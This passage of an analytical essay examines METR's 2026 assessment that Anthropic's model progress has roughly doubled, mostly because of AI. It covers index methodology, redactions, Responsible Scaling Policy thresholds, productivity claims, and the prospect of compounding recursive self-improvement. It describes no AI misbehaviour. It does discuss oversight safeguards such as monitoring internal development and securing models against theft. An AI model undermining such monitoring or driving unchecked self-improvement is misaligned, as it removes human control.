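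This answers the charge that nothing is new, but it doesn't answer the more important part of the objection. Decades of loops that vary, test and select did not produce an explosion, so the existence of such a loop is weak evidence that an explosion is coming. The new target makes stronger feedback possible, but whether it happens depends on how much better each agent is than the last at building its successor. Direct tests of that have so far compared only one generation of improver with another.

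## How far AI is speeding up AI development inside companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the extra speed. Nobody can put an earlier and a later Claude in charge of the same company and compare the results, so METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, checked whether the pace had changed, and tried to work out why.

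METR's work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to hold about fifteen interviews and study internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered three models from the second half of 2026 that Anthropic had not released. METR did not ask to try these models itself.

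### The capability index and its slope

METR's main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test is a poor guide to several years of progress, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. An index that combines many tests typically assumes that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

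Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.11, a model should score 75% when its capability is 10 points above the test's difficulty, 90% when it is 20 points above, and 96% when it is 30 points above. The last 10 points of capability add only 6 percentage points to the score, so the index needs harder tests to tell the strongest models apart. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, says Anthropic's version probably uses a larger set of internal tests than Epoch's.

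A researcher can look for a change of pace by plotting each model's capability against its date, then fitting one straight line to the models before a chosen point and another to those after it. METR did this for Anthropic's models and found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user's reworking of METR's graph, puts the later slope at about 29 points a year on the index, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

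METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

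The assumption matters so much because a one-point gain on the index may not represent the same improvement at every level. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index's points to IQ points. Going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Anthropic's recent gains are higher on the scale than its earlier ones, so if the index exaggerated gains in the upper range by a quarter, a measured ratio of 1.9 would correspond to a true ratio of about 1.5.

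METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on other evidence, much of it confidential. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with it, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### Whether the pace really doubled

A straight line can hide a one-time jump, and there may have been one at Mythos, which belongs to a larger family of models than Opus, Anthropic's previous best. A company can move to a larger family without becoming faster at research. If 5 of the past year's 29 points had come from a single jump, the other 24 would be only 1.6 times the old rate. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matches the data quite well. A jump with no change of slope doesn't fit as well, because the unreleased models continue the rise. With the public models alone, it would be much easier to argue that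 there had only been a jump.

The old rate may also have been unusually low, which METR lists among the reasons it could be overestimating the acceleration. Its estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and it offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading.

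*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR's finding covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. It may not hold for messier work. A model can get much better at fixing code that fails a test without getting better at deciding which experiment to run, and the second skill may matter more to the next round of research. But METR also says that the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

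None of these objections alone eliminates the acceleration. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is harder to dismiss because it comes from METR's own data. The public evidence makes a faster pace likely, but a doubling is only a reasonable central guess.

### What made development faster

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace has exactly doubled and the 80% is a share of the extra speed, then without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace had risen only to 1.4 times the old rate, the same share would mean that AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

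The argument that AI caused a large share of the acceleration rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR expected no marked acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. For progress to accelerate markedly, some input to research would have had to grow much faster than before, and METR is confident that this input was not the computing power used for training. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

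The last step is weaker than it looks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index also roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024. The likely cause was a new kind of training, in which a model practises reasoning through problems at length and receives a reward for correct answers. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup, yet the faster pace lasted. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025, which could be the same training method arriving a year later.

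METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but thinks AI's share has grown since. It had access to Anthropic's figures on progress in this kind of training, so it was in a good position to compare the explanations. But it could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress, so readers can't tell how well it answered the objection.

In interviews, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled skipping some experiments when coding a single idea took a day or two, and said that the staff now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

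Ball also argues in Hyperdimensional that companies need computing power to run AI as well as to train it. Since METR's baseline period, the leading companies have enormously increased the computing power they use to run AI that writes code, designs experiments and produces training data. If Ball is right, AI is still the cause of the faster pace, but less of the gain counts as feedback. For example, suppose AI does ten times as much research work as a year ago because the company runs its models on five times as many chips and each chip gets twice as much done. Only the factor of two comes from better AI, since the factor of five comes from spending on chips and would stop growing if the company stopped buying them.

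Ball also suspects that it is mostly people who specify the "well-specified tasks", which would make this what he calls weak recursion. But "well-specified tasks" refers to the tests that measure the models, and has little to do with how Anthropic divides up its research. METR's interviews better support his conclusion. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers did describe "signs of life" that suggest such contributions could come soon.

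### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The full version ran to about 100 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The published version includes a table of what METR saw but could not describe, such as details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

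Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But the details are commercially sensitive, and he argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

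His reasoning is plausible for a training method that a competitor could copy. It is less convincing for figures such as the share of progress that came from hiring, which would help readers judge the 80% but be of little use to a competitor. A regulator or a second group of evaluators could also check the evidence without anyone publishing it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of Claude for the work, and it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. The best sign of METR's independence is that its staff reported much more acceleration than they had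 expected.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has made commitments that depend on how close the ratio is to 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

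Anthropic's public position has moved towards the threshold over the year. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a small staff survey that was weak evidence about risk, and gave too little attention to the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI could do all of it.

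In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but put it at less than a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. The private version of the report was less firm. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

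In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told potential investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

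Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the project and has not read the unredacted report. Her conclusion is reasonable if the pace has doubled, but the policy's wording leaves room for argument. METR compared the present rate with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. If Anthropic progressed slowly for a time before late 2025, the ratio under the policy is lower than 1.9. METR's central guess is also that AI alone accounts for a factor of only about 1.7, so the answer may depend on whether the policy requires AI to account for the whole doubling or most of it.

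The threshold of 2 is hard to use as a warning because the measurement is so uncertain. With a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, Anthropic could honestly report being below the threshold for months after crossing it. The company could avoid this by taking the planned precautions as soon as the range included 2.

### What staff and companies report about AI's help

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal emoji polls in October, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

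Such figures are hard to believe if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold gain very unlikely. The essay takes such a gain to mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and in thinking as well as in coding.

People can be right that they work faster and still overstate how much more they achieve. In the survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but the other nine may be unnecessary.

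Counts of code have a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless calculates from the increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not double the pace of progress if large experiments and training runs took as long as before.

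Anthropic and OpenAI also track how much of the work AI can lead. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year.

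That extrapolation assumes the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the first quarter. It may not be, since a company will naturally start with the tasks AI does best. The 26% measures loop closure, so it is also a poor guide to speed. Claude could lead a project that took as long as it would have taken a person, or save a lot of time on a project that a person led.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This helps explain how OpenAI could say it had reached its goal when Naam found that its models were reliable without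 help only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Agents that need regular help can still be useful, but the time people have to supervise them limits how many a company can use. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

### Why a doubled rate may not keep rising

METR's two straight lines show a single change of speed. Within each period, they assume that the index rises at a constant rate.

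Feedback at half the strength needed to sustain itself can produce this result, as in the earlier example of a company whose pace doubled and then levelled off. METR's finding is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop has a little under 0.6 of the necessary strength. The finding is harder to reconcile with Naam's lower range, unless much of the acceleration came from chips, hiring or new training methods.

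If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the coming year will bring as much progress as two years did at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles again now, and again after every further two years' worth of progress, the next two years' worth would take six months, the following two would take three months, then six weeks, and so on, with no limit to the progress that would fit into a single year. Real development could not continue this way indefinitely, because training and testing take time, but the calculation shows how Cotra can write that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds.

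METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration because it found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project. It also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. Published estimates of the ratio have risen too, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to METR's 1.9, but the increase came from adding the latest unreleased models, so it depends on a handful of scores.

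A second measurement a year later could distinguish a higher but steady pace from a rising one. If the index rose by about 29 points again, the pace would have increased once and then held steady. A rise of 58 would be strong evidence of compounding. A result in between would be hard to interpret, because METR's confidence interval for the current rate runs from about 23 to 43 points a year. A rise of 40 points, for example, could mean that progress had sped up again or that METR's first estimate was too low.

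A method from Epoch AI could help. It fits several curves to past data, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compares how well each predicts results that were not used to fit it. This is fairer than choosing the curve that looks best afterwards. The method would still need tests that are difficult for the newest models, and Anthropic's current tests are increasingly saturated.

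Measuring other companies would help show whether coding agents caused Anthropic's faster pace. If they did, OpenAI, which also has capable agents, should show a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024. According to nostalgebraist, the industry's frontier has not yet sped up twice. But that record covers only released models, and Anthropic's acceleration is clearest in its unreleased models.

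Anthropic finished training Model 4, the newest model in METR's data, in September or October 2026. Any help it gives Anthropic's researchers can appear only in the scores of later models, so METR's data can't yet reflect it.
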